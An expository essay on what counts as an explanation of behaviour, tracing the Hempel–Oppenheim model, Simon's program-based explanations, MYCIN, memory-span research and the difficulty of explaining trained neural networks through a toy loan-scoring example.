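# What Counts as an Explanation of Behaviour, in People and in Machines

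## The question of what an explanation of behaviour is

An explanation of behaviour answers the question of why a person, an animal or a machine did what it did. People ask why a friend stopped calling, why traders panicked, or why a bank's computer turned down a loan. It is hard to say what makes one answer an explanation and another just a true remark about the case. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s. Psychologists need some view of it to do their work, and computer scientists took up the question once programs began to make or advise on decisions about people.

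*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) traces the underlying distinction back to Aristotle, who separated knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so. The physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem did not think science needed the second kind of knowledge. They wanted to judge a physical theory by how well it describes things, not by how well it explains them. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim disagreed with them, and the modern debate starts with their paper *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948).

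Hempel and Oppenheim's terms are still in use. The *explanandum* is what needs explaining, and the *explanans* is what explains it. Hempel and Oppenheim applied both words to sentences, so their explanandum is a description of an event rather than the event itself. Later writers use *explanandum* more loosely for the event or regularity itself, and *explanans* for the set of facts and laws that account for it. The stricter usage is still a useful reminder that an explanation addresses only some of an event's endless features. An explanation of why a bank refused a loan, for example, doesn't explain why the letter arrived on a Tuesday.

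Explaining differs from describing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can accurately describe what a species looks like without explaining how it came to look that way. Explaining also seems to differ from predicting. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets a sailor predict a storm but does not explain it, because the same change in the atmosphere causes both the drop and the storm.

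People most often confuse explaining with justifying, partly because English uses the same word for both. Someone who "explains" a decision may be defending it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) includes an analysis by the computer scientist Ed Felten, who pointed out that a person can understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions fit a legal or moral code. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) lists questions that the subject of an automated decision might ask, including whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. An account of how the decision came about may help answer either question, but it doesn't by itself settle whether anyone should have decided that way.

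### Laws plus facts

Hempel and Oppenheim began with a thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury first drops a little and then rises fast. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, and the glass expands, giving the mercury more room. It rises when the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that this account contains two kinds of statements. Some report particular facts, such as that the tube is glass, that it holds mercury, and that it went into hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

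They took that to be the pattern of all explanation of this kind, and the name for it is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "involving laws"). A sound explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. The explanandum follows deductively from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains at least one general law, and the deduction would fail without it.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
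4. The explanans is true.

The fourth condition requires the statements that do the explaining to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only good evidence for them, but rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation one year and stop being one the next, when new evidence came in. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct, although people had once had good reason to believe it.

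Explanation and prediction therefore have the same logical form. Deriving the storm from laws and facts is a prediction if done beforehand and an explanation if done afterwards. Many everyday explanations could not have been used as predictions. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed" would not have let anyone predict the accident, since many cars with blown tyres stay upright. Hempel and Oppenheim called such explanations incomplete.

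Hempel and Oppenheim also thought the model covered human behaviour, and they answered three common objections. The first was that human actions are unique and unrepeatable. They replied that every physical event is too, and that a law needs only certain characteristics to recur. The second was that what people do depends on their past. The same is true of some magnetic materials, and physicists have still found regularities in them. The third and most serious was that a person who acts for the sake of a goal seems to be pulled by something in the future. They replied that the goal can't produce the action, since it may never come about. A desire for the goal and a belief about how to reach it produce the action, and the person has both before acting. Motives therefore belong among the particular facts in the explanans, along with the mercury and the hot water.

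This reply allows motives as explanations, but because it is easy to make up a motive after the fact, Hempel and Oppenheim required an independent way to test for the motive and a general law connecting motives of that sort with actions of that sort. Empathy with the people involved cannot replace these requirements. They borrowed an example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel: when a town has been heavily bombed for a long time, it seems understandable that morale should collapse, and just as understandable that the townspeople should turn defiant. An account that would have seemed equally convincing for either outcome does not explain the one that occurred.

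### The flagpole and its shadow

The best-known objection to the model comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A vertical flagpole stands on level ground in sunshine. Call its height h, the length of its shadow s, and the angle of the sun above the horizon θ. Light travels in straight lines, so pole, shadow and sunbeam form a right-angled triangle, and

s = h / tan θ.

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The shadow's length follows from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and nearly everyone accepts this as an explanation of why the shadow is that long.

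The equation can be rearranged to h = s tan θ, so that the length of the shadow, the angle and the same law entail the height of the pole. This argument also meets all four conditions, but the pole is ten metres tall because somebody made it that tall, not because its shadow is ten metres long. Valentino and Freitas (2022) set out both arguments premise by premise in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, and the only difference is that one fact and the conclusion swap places. The deduction is still valid after the swap, but it no longer explains its conclusion.

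Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, reports that in 1965 Hempel considered adding a rule to the model that the explaining facts must come before what they explain. He declined, even though without the rule one can "explain" a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week later. The rule would do little to solve the flagpole problem, since the pole and its shadow are there at practically the same moment.

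Bromberger tried a cleverer repair, using laws with an "unless" in them. A pendulum's period depends on the length of its string, so no pendulum swings with a certain period unless its string has a certain length. The converse is false, because a pendulum hanging still can have a string of that length. On his proposal, then, the length can explain the period but the period cannot explain the length. This gets the pendulum right, but Salmon judged that a 1974 critique by Paul Teller had shown that the proposal fails even for the cases Bromberger meant it to cover.

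A different response is to deny that explanation has a fixed direction. In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) described a tower whose builder chose its height so that its shadow would fall across a particular terrace. The shadow seems to explain the tower. Hempel and Oppenheim's treatment of motives, however, suggests that the builder's desire for a shadow, which existed before the tower did, explains the height, and that the actual shadow still explains nothing about it.

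The natural diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel could not simply rely on this, because he and most early defenders of the model thought the idea of a cause was obscure. They hoped to analyse it in terms of laws, so that, roughly, one event causes another when a regularity links events of the two sorts. The flagpole is a problem for this analysis too, because the regularity links pole and shadow in both directions.

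Other counterexamples concern relevance. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. These cases suggest that prediction is a poor guide to explanation, though how poor is disputed. Valentino and Freitas hold that an adequate explanation must have predictive power, but that predictive power is not enough. Salmon describes a case that counts against even the requirement of predictive power. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, so untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis. But only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop it, so the right prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

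The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to respond to the problems of direction and relevance. One is to keep the idea that an explanation shows that what it explains was to be expected, and add a requirement that deals with these problems. The other is to reject that idea. Those who prefer the second response often cite an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Someone can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that the knock of a knee against the desk caused it, without stating a law or deducing anything. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" in such a remark implicitly asserts that some law exists.

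### A loan refusal

The same trouble arises with machines, and a very small one is enough to show it. Imagine a bank that scores loan applications by the formula

score = 3I − 4M + 2P + A,

where I is the applicant's income in tens of thousands, M is the number of missed payments on record, P is 1 if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the applicant is over 40 and 0 otherwise. The program approves any application that scores 10 or more and refuses the rest.

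An applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment, who lives outside the favoured postcodes and is not over 40, has I = 4, M = 1, P = 0 and A = 0. The score is 12 − 4 + 0 + 0 = 8, so the program refuses the loan. In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, the refusal is the explanandum, the four inputs are the particular facts, and the formula and the cut-off stand in for the laws. These aren't laws of nature, since they apply at only one bank and only until someone edits the program. But philosophers disagree about whether the narrow generalisations of biology and economics are laws, and some hold that such generalisations can explain even if they aren't. If the formula and the cut-off can serve as laws, the refusal can be deduced from them and the inputs, as Hempel and Oppenheim require.

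The deduction also works backwards. Suppose a clerk knows that the score was 8, and knows the income, postcode and age, but has lost the payment record. The formula gives 8 = 12 − 4M, so M = 1. Even without the score, the clerk could infer from the refusal that 12 − 4M is less than 10, so M is greater than one half and, being a whole number, must be at least one. This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't explain why the applicant missed a payment. That happened before the bank ran the program, perhaps because of an illness or a lost job. As with the flagpole, deduction alone does not separate cause from effect.

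The derivation also does not address justification. The formula gives two points for a postcode and one for being over 40, and someone who follows every step of the arithmetic may still think that a bank should not award points for either.

### Why trained networks are harder

The loan scorer is easy to read because somebody wrote it. That person decided that a missed payment should take four points off the score, and one can ask them why. Early AI systems were larger, but people wrote their rules too. Mattioli and colleagues describe MYCIN, which applied explicit rules to help doctors choose drugs against infections and could answer their questions about its advice and the reasoning behind it.

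Suppose the bank now replaces its formula with a neural network. The network multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over several layers to produce an output. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on past loans, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded results, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps many times. In the formula, a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by four points, whereas in the network its effect depends on a great many weights and may vary with income, age and everything else in the file. Mittelstadt and colleagues write of functions whose internal state consists of "millions of interdependent values", and today's large language models have billions of weights.

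Felten treated confidentiality and complexity as separate problems. A bank could solve the first by publishing its network, so that anyone could read every weight. The difficulty would remain, because nobody wrote the network's rule or could say what it was.

This is awkward for the 1948 model because the deduction still works. The weights, the inputs and the cut-off entail the refusal exactly as the formula did, and the premises are true and can be tested by anyone with a computer. If the formula could stand in for a law, it is hard to see why the weights could not, and then a printout of several million multiplications meets all four conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim might have accepted that. They warned against confusing understanding with a feeling of familiarity, and pointed out that relativity theory is much stranger to most people than the things it explains. But relativity is a compact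 theory that physicists can learn and use, whereas neither the refused applicant nor the bank can do anything with the printout.

Three papers that are not about loan-scoring networks offer different accounts of what is missing. The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), argued that a computer program can explain a person's behaviour if it produces that behaviour step by step. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Causal and Unification Approaches to Explanation Unified—Causally* (2004), set out to combine two rival traditions, one that looks for the causes that made a difference to the outcome and one that values deriving many facts from few patterns of argument. Ryan Smith, in *Explanation, understanding, and control* (2014), proposed that understanding why something happened means having a representation of a successful explanation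 and being able to use it to form rational intentions. All three papers have been available to people who work on explaining AI for some time. Mueller and colleagues list them in the bibliography of their review for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and count Strevens's paper among the key references from the philosophy of science.

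## Simon's answer: a program that produces the behaviour step by step

The central example in Simon's 1992 article is a woman standing on a street in Singapore, talking in Tamil to two other women. Simon asked what it would take to explain her behaviour.

One thing to explain is why she speaks Tamil rather than Chinese, Malay or English, which are all more common in Singapore. The obvious answer is that Tamils migrated there from southern India. But this explains her Tamil only if migrants sometimes keep their ancestors' language for a generation or more, and it doesn't tell us when they do. We also need to explain the migration, which requires knowing what conditions made people leave and a general principle that connects such conditions with leaving home.

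Simon compared this pattern to a fugue with two themes. The first is antecedent events. Her presence leads back to a migration, the migration leads back to conditions around Madras, and with enough data one could carry on to the Big Bang. The second theme is the laws that turn each situation into the next. Hempel and Oppenheim also asked for facts and laws, so this may look like the 1948 model again. The difference is that Simon wanted laws of a particular kind, state-transition laws, which give a system's next state from its present state and its input:

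next state = F(present state, input).

Mathematicians call an equation of this form a difference equation. A savings account that pays 2 per cent a year follows a simple one, in which next year's balance is 1.02 times this year's. Starting from 100, it gives 102, then 104.04, and so on. The differential equations of astronomy describe the motion of planets in the same way, except that time runs continuously instead of in steps. In both cases the explanation gives the system's whole path as well as where it ends up.

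This form rules out some of the backward arguments that the 1948 model wrongly accepted as explanations. Inferring a flagpole's height from its shadow, for example, does not derive a later state from an earlier one. But order in time is not enough. A barometer falls before a storm, so a rule that predicts the storm from the barometer would have the right form without explaining the storm. Simon wrote of "causal mechanisms", but he doesn't explain in his article how a causal mechanism differs from a reliable sequence.

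### Programs as theories

Simon then claimed that a computer program is literally a system of difference equations. For each possible state of the computer and each possible input, the program determines the next state. The computer's memory holds both the initial conditions and the program, which serves as the laws. A theory about how something changes can therefore be a program, and running the program is a way to derive the theory's implications. Simon saw no difference in principle between explaining the movements of Mars with a program that contains Newton's laws and explaining speech with a program that contains laws of language.

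The idea was by then more than thirty years old. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, had written that a program of elementary processes explains an organism's behaviour by generating it. They denied that they were comparing brains with computers. In their view, a program is no more an analogy to behaviour than a differential equation is to the electrical circuit it describes.

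Still, a program that simulates someone proving theorems really does prove them, unlike a simulation of Mars, which doesn't orbit anything. Running it therefore tests whether the processes in the theory are enough for the task. Newell and colleagues ran this test with the Logic Theorist, a program for finding proofs in elementary logic. They gave it the first 52 theorems from a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and let it use the theorems it had already proved. It proved 38 of them. Then they wiped those results from its memory and gave it one of the later theorems alone. It failed, although it had previously proved that theorem in about ten seconds. When they restored a single earlier theorem, it found a longer proof in fifteen minutes.

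Like the program, people do better with a well-chosen hint, and Newell and colleagues counted this as evidence that the program resembled a human solver. They gave more weight to the fact that it found proofs at all. Earlier theories had named processes such as searching and evaluating without showing that any combination of them could solve a problem. The program's success doesn't show that people use the same processes, since a program using different processes might do equally well.

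### A puzzle move and a cook's intuition

At one point, Simon pretended that the Tamil woman was telling her friends how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Take three discs on peg A, with peg C as the destination. Only the smallest disc can move, and it can go to B or C. A solver could try both and follow every branch, but people mostly search more selectively, using rules of thumb that psychologists call heuristics. One such strategy needs only two rules:

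- If the goal is to move a disc to a peg and nothing blocks it, move it.
- If smaller discs block it, set a new goal of moving the largest of them to the remaining peg.

The solver starts with the goal of getting the largest disc to C. The other two discs are on top of it, so the second rule sets the goal of moving the middle disc to B. The smallest disc blocks that move, so the same rule sets the goal of moving the smallest disc to C. Nothing blocks this move, so the first rule moves the disc.

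The state here includes both the positions of the discs and the list of unfinished goals in the solver's memory, so one visible move takes several steps to explain. Another player might keep no such list and work out each move by looking at the discs. Simon therefore spoke of more than one program for the Tower of Hanoi. Explaining a particular person's move requires the program that person was using, and Simon looked for it by comparing programs with records of people thinking aloud.

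He then admitted that he had been joking, and that the woman was really talking about a recipe. A friend asks her how long the dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once and adds that she has no rules and just uses her intuition. Simon thought this remark accurately described the psychology of expertise. Intuition, he wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. She can't describe how this happens, just as most people can't say which features let them recognise a friend.

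A program can produce behaviour step by step using productions, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions hold. A production resembles the stimulus-response link in older behaviourist psychology, but its condition can concern what is in memory, including goals, as well as what is in the surroundings. In Simon's example of a doctor, symptoms trigger either a diagnosis or a request for further tests. Once the diagnosis is in memory, it triggers knowledge about treatment.

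MYCIN, an early medical program, contained several hundred productions of this sort. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the computer scientist William Clancey examined one with four conditions: the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, the only evidence so far is circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. When all four hold, the rule fires and adds to memory some evidence that *E. coli* or one of two other organisms is responsible. This new evidence changes which rules can fire next.

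MYCIN could also print its rules as explanations. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The developers realised that doctors might find the rule helpful if it were displayed in English. A doctor could reply "WHY" to a question from the program to see the rule that needed the answer, then type "WHY" again to see the rule or goal that the first rule served.

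Clancey hoped to use these displays to teach medical students but found that they left out a good deal. One rule in effect told MYCIN not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A student might also wonder why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids. The answer could be simply that the program tried rules in the order people had entered them, and the relevant rules were numbers 535 and 543.

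That answer correctly explains what MYCIN did, though it would disappoint a student. None of MYCIN's steps used the facts about teeth. Those facts help explain why doctors wanted the tetracycline rule. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues regarded such reasons as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later called them design rationales, written after the fact, which help readers see why someone wrote the rule but don't prove it correct.

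### Laws that describe and models that begin to explain

Much of psychology consists of relationships between quantities rather than programs. A typical finding is that when one quantity goes up, another does too. Simon called such laws very weak and merely descriptive. He thought better of an equation such as y = 80x + 300, provided the experimenter knows the two constants beforehand and they measure something about how the system is built, such as how fast it stores information. Simon called a law like this a model and said that it "begins to explain".

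His example concerns how many words someone can repeat back after hearing or reading them once. Three measurements go into it. Without rehearsal, short-term memory keeps its contents for about two seconds. It takes about 300 milliseconds to fetch a familiar unit, or chunk, from long-term memory, and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce a syllable. If people can keep only what they can rehearse within the two seconds, the longest list they can hold satisfies

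2000 = 300C + 80S,

where C is the number of chunks in the list and S the number of syllables. For a list of one-syllable words, S equals C, so 380C = 2000 and C is about 5.3. For three-syllable words S is 3C, so 540C = 2000 and C is about 3.7. The equation doesn't describe memory changing from moment to moment, but it does give a reason why longer words leave room for fewer of them.

Most of the evidence comes from Zhang and Simon (1985), *STM capacity for Chinese words and idioms*. Some psychologists thought that short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, and others thought that it holds whatever a person can say in about two seconds. Chinese is useful for comparing the two ideas because a character has one syllable, most words have two and most idioms have four. Six native speakers read out lists of each kind and then wrote down what they remembered. Their spans were 6.58 characters,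 4.58 words and 3.00 idioms, or 6.58, 9.16 and 12.00 syllables, so neither the number of chunks nor the number of syllables was constant.

Zhang and Simon fitted an equation that included the time to fetch a chunk and say its first syllable, and the time to say each further syllable. They did the same for English lists from earlier experiments.

| Material | Syllables per item | Measured span | Span from fitted equation |
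|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 1 | 6.58 | 6.47 |
| Chinese words | 2 | 4.58 | 4.66 |
| Chinese idioms | 4 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| English one-syllable words | 1 | 7 | 7.11 |
| English two-syllable words | 2 | 7 | 5.98 |
| English three-syllable words | 3 | 6 | 5.16 |

An equation with two adjustable numbers should come close to three data points, so the close fit to the Chinese data is weak evidence for it. Simon's own test is whether the numbers agree with measurements made for some other purpose. Zhang and Simon compared them with data on how fast people read English words, which give about 400 milliseconds for a one-syllable word and 84 for each extra syllable. Their fitted values for English were 281 and 53. They regarded this as good support, since the values differ by less than a factor of two. With the reading times in place of the fitted values, the equation correctly predicts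 that longer words reduce the span, but the spans it gives are too low, at 5.0 one-syllable words and 3.5 three-syllable words when people managed 7 and 6. The 1992 figures are low by a similar amount, partly because the later equation adds 80 milliseconds for a first syllable that the earlier one had already counted.

The better evidence for the model comes from cases where it gives us reason to expect the law to fail. If people remember a list by rehearsing its sounds, they should do badly with symbols that have no familiar sound. Chinese characters contain components called radicals, which every literate reader recognises but many of which have no common spoken name. Zhang and Simon found a span of only about three for such radicals, against more than six for whole characters. The span was also about three for lists of characters that all sound alike, such as the many pronounced "gong".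 The correlation between word length and span alone would have given no reason to expect either result.

Simon had moved from formula to mechanism in the same way in his own research. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he recalled his fascination with word counts. About half the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times, which fits the formula 1/(i(i + 1)) for the share of words that occur i times. To explain the formula he had found, he pictured a book growing one word at a time. Whenever the writer reuses a word that has appeared k times, the group of words with k appearances loses a member and the group with k + 1 gains one. He looked for the proportions at which these gains and losses balance, and so explained the pattern as the result of a process.

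### Giving an effect a name

The philosopher Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, was more critical than Simon of using laws to explain behaviour. Psychologists have found many regularities and named them "effects". In the McGurk effect, someone who watches a mouth form one consonant while hearing a recording of another seems to hear something closer to the consonant they see. A psychologist might say that a listener misheard a syllable because of the McGurk effect, but Cummins's point is that this only names what happened. He compared it to the claim by Molière's doctors that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

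For Cummins, then, the laws of psychology themselves need explaining, and the explanation is how the system works. He imagined two machines that multiply. One uses the method of partial products that children learn at school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, whereas the other machine's time depends mainly on the number of digits. Somebody could discover this "linearity effect" by timing the machines and use it to make excellent predictions. But the effect exists because of the adding procedure, and citing the effect would not explain any particular delay.

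Cummins called his alternative functional analysis. It breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities and shows how a program could organise them so that together they amount to the original one, much as an assembly line breaks down the making of a car. Simon's definition doesn't require this breakdown. With three discs, the Tower of Hanoi has only 27 possible arrangements, so an observer could write down the move a particular player makes in each. The table would count as a set of state-transition laws, and a computer running it would reproduce every move the player makes. Yet it would explain hardly any of those moves, because it would only list them. The two rules about goals and blocking discs explain more, since they break the player's skill into simpler steps, and they also work for four discs or ten.

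### The trace of a loan refusal

The loan scorer is a program, so Simon's account applies to it directly. For the applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment, the running total goes through these states:

1. The total starts at 0.
2. The program adds 3 × 4 for income, making 12.
3. It subtracts 4 × 1 for the missed payment, leaving 8.
4. It adds 2 × 0 for the postcode, leaving 8.
5. It adds 0 for age, leaving 8.
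6. It compares 8 with the cut-off of 10 and refuses the loan.

A record like this, called a trace, explains the refusal by Simon's standard because each state follows from the previous one by a rule in the program, and the last state is the refusal. The trace is also complete and true, which psychologists usually can't claim about a theory of a person.

The trace takes the multipliers 3, −4, 2 and 1 as given. Simon allowed this. For many purposes, he wrote, one can accept the contents of memory at the start as initial conditions and leave their origin to "another day and another theory". One can study how an expert cook makes dinner without studying how she learned to cook. Where a person wrote the formula, the other theory concerns that person's reasons. Where the bank trained the multipliers, or weights, on past loans, it concerns the training, which follows state-transition laws of its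 own:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error.

Suppose that partway through training the income weight is 3 and the missed-payment weight is −3.5. The next borrower in the file has the same details as the applicant and a recorded repayment score of 8. The current weights give 3 × 4 − 3.5 × 1 = 8.5, which is half a point too high. If the error is half the square of this difference, its slope for each weight is the difference times the corresponding input. With a step size of 0.1, training lowers the income weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 4, from 3 to 2.8, and the missed-payment weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, from −3.5 to −3.55. The same borrower would now score 7.65, which is closer to 8.

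There are therefore two things to explain. The trace explains why this applicant was refused, given the weights, and the training history explains why the weights have the values they do. Similarly, the Tamil woman's vocabulary and grammar help to explain the sentence she is speaking now, and the migration helps to explain why she has that vocabulary and grammar.

### A trace too long to follow

If we replace the formula with a large neural network, a complete trace still exists. It is the long printout of multiplications that also seemed to meet the conditions of the 1948 model. But a network with a billion weights typically performs about a billion multiplications for a single output, and someone checking one per second without stopping would need nearly 32 years.

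Simon might not have worried about length itself. In 1958 Newell and colleagues pointed out that they knew everything in the Logic Theorist's memory but could not predict everything it would do without working through the program by hand. They still considered it an explanation of problem solving. But only the Logic Theorist's runs were long, and its set of methods was small enough for a logician to read and discuss. In the network, the readable part is a few lines about multiplying and adding, which would be much the same if the network recognised cats. Nearly everything that lets it assess loans is in the weights. Simon's division of labour treats these as initial conditions, and so takes as given most of what needs explaining.

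Simon wrote that "the game will be over" if psychologists ever have direct evidence of the exact sequence of processes in the brain. Neural network researchers have had that kind of access to their networks from the start. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that they know every connection, the dynamics of every unit, the learning rule and the entire history of training. It concludes that a meaningful understanding "still eludes us", as does a benchmark for what would count as one. Lillicrap and Kording reported the same experience in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code. But nobody they knew felt able to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to its weights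 and operations.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives a reason to doubt that a long trace fails to explain only because people lack the memory and patience to read it. She grants that one can always trace a program's execution, though for some programs the checking would take longer than a human lifetime. But even a reader with a memory so large that a billion multiplications were as easy to read as six lines are for a clerk might not know how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each contributed. With a neural network, such a reader would know how the learning procedure works but not what procedure the network had learned.

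Lillicrap and Kording argued that people need compact explanations. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody had found a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks for complicated tasks might have no short description, because the world the networks learn from is full of arbitrary facts, such as what balloons are made of and who tends to carry them. So they recommended explaining how a network learns instead of how it works once trained. This fits Simon's scheme well, since a learning rule is a compact state-transition law. But the rule produces nothing without data, and *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether our account of vision must then include a whole dataset of images. The refused applicant would similarly get a short learning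 rule and a file of several million old loans in place of several million weights.

Others were more hopeful that a trained network has a short description of its own. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) concedes that there may not be a satisfying one, but argues that we can reasonably expect something more compressed than a list of every weight and activity value. Cummins's distinction between analysing a capacity and analysing the parts of the machine that has it helps specify what such a description would have to contain. He drew the distinction because the parts of a computer often do things that have no place in an account of the task. The network's parts carry out the multiplications, whereas a functional analysis would identify simpler abilities that together make up judging a loan, such as estimating whether an income is steady. Nobody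 can identify these abilities just by reading the printout.

If an explanation only has to produce the behaviour step by step, then the network's trace meets the standard, but only trivially. Every program would explain its own output, and so would an exact copy of the program, which takes no insight to make. The standard was demanding in psychology because nobody can copy the program out of a person's head. A psychologist had to invent one, and if it matched the person's behaviour over many steps, that was a discovery.

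The trace rules out false accounts of the refusal, and because it is executable, an engineer can change something and run it again. But it doesn't distinguish the important steps from the unimportant ones. Even the six-line trace of the loan scorer gives the addition of zero for the postcode as much space as the subtraction of four for the missed payment, and in a trace of a billion lines a reader can't tell which ones to look at.

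## Choosing the level: goals, program or physical parts

A physicist could in principle describe a loan refusal in more detail than a trace of a billion multiplications does, by describing how charge moved through the chip's transistors. Nobody wants that description, and the reason we can do without it might also let us do without the multiplications.

### Genes without quarks

Simon thought that we can explain a complex system at several levels, and that work on a higher level needn't wait for the lower ones. His example was genetics. Mendel worked out how organisms inherit traits while treating genes as units with no known internal structure. Fifty years later biologists located the genes in chromosomes, and half a century after that they explained the structure of chromosomes in terms of DNA. "Two levels of reduction and still no quarks!" Simon wrote, although he had no doubt that DNA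 consists of atoms and atoms ultimately of quarks.

Simon thought psychology was in the same position. At what he called the symbolic level, a psychologist describes goals, remembered facts and productions, in steps that last hundreds of milliseconds or more. At the physiological level, a neuroscientist describes how neurons carry out those steps. Simon saw these accounts as complementary. The higher-level processes can in principle be reduced to the lower-level ones, but a psychologist can write the state-transition laws for solving a puzzle without knowing how that reduction works. Neuroscientists would then need to explain how neurons and small groups of them store and transmit information, and help build a "bridge theory" that connects those groups to the symbols. They wouldn't have to explain a conversation directly in terms of neurons.

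The level can change the answer to a simple question, such as whether the mind does one thing at a time. Brain tissue works in parallel, but attention is a bottleneck, so few people can hold a technical conversation while driving through heavy traffic. Similarly, an ordinary computer's circuits do many things at once while it executes its program one or a few steps at a time.

### Four rooms and an insulated wall

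Simon was confident that we can leave out the lower-level details partly because of mathematics he had done with the economist Albert Ando. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied *nearly decomposable* systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Each group behaves almost independently in the short run, and one variable per group is enough to describe what happens in the long run.

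Suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, are in a row in a house that loses no heat to the outside. Open doors join A to B and C to D, but an insulated wall separates B from C. Every minute, each room's temperature moves towards that of the room through its door by 40 per cent of the difference between them. The temperatures of B and C also move towards each other, each by 2 per cent of their difference.

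| Minutes | A | B | C | D | Average of A and B | Average of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 24.9 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 24.6 | 10.4 |

After three minutes, the rooms within each pair are nearly at the same temperature, while the gap between the pairs has only fallen from 15 degrees to 14.3. From here on we can forget the separate rooms and follow the two averages. Only one room in each pair touches the wall, so each average moves by about 1 per cent of the gap per minute, and

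new gap = 0.98 × old gap.

This predicts a gap of 4.5 degrees after an hour. The full calculation for four rooms gives 4.7.

If another open door replaces the wall, B and C also exchange 40 per cent of their temperature difference. From the same starting temperatures, the gap after one minute is then 11.8 degrees. If A and B swap starting temperatures, and C and D do too, the averages are still 25 and 10, but the gap after one minute is 6.2 degrees. The averages no longer determine what happens next. With the wall in place, the same swap changes the gap only from 14.8 to 14.6 degrees.

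Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strength of the links between groups. The accuracy also depends on how strongly the parts within each group are linked. If the door between A and B were almost shut, for example, their average would be a poor summary of either room, however thick the wall between B and C.

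### Looking for the groups in a trained network

Engineers deliberately separate a chip's arithmetic from its physics by building circuits that treat a range of voltages as the same digit, so small fluctuations don't affect the multiplications. That's why nobody needs the physicist's account of the loan refusal unless the chip is faulty.

Nobody designed a similar boundary above the multiplications in a neural network. In a typical layer, every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, and the basic training rule doesn't reward keeping the links between groups of units weak. Simon expected most natural phenomena to be roughly hierarchical, but a trained network might not be, because its groups of units might strongly affect each other.

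The vision scientist David Marr distinguished problems that yield to a systematic analysis of the task from those that depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". He called theories of the latter "Type 2". The philosopher Zerilli recounts this distinction in *Explaining machine learning decisions* and puts both neural networks and human beings in the Type 2 class.

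A densely connected network may still have groups. Suppose each thermometer in the house reported a different mixture of all four temperatures. Every reading would depend on all the others, although the wall would still be there. Similarly, a network's groups might appear only after someone combines the activity of its units into better variables, and finding those variables requires experiments on the network's internal parts.

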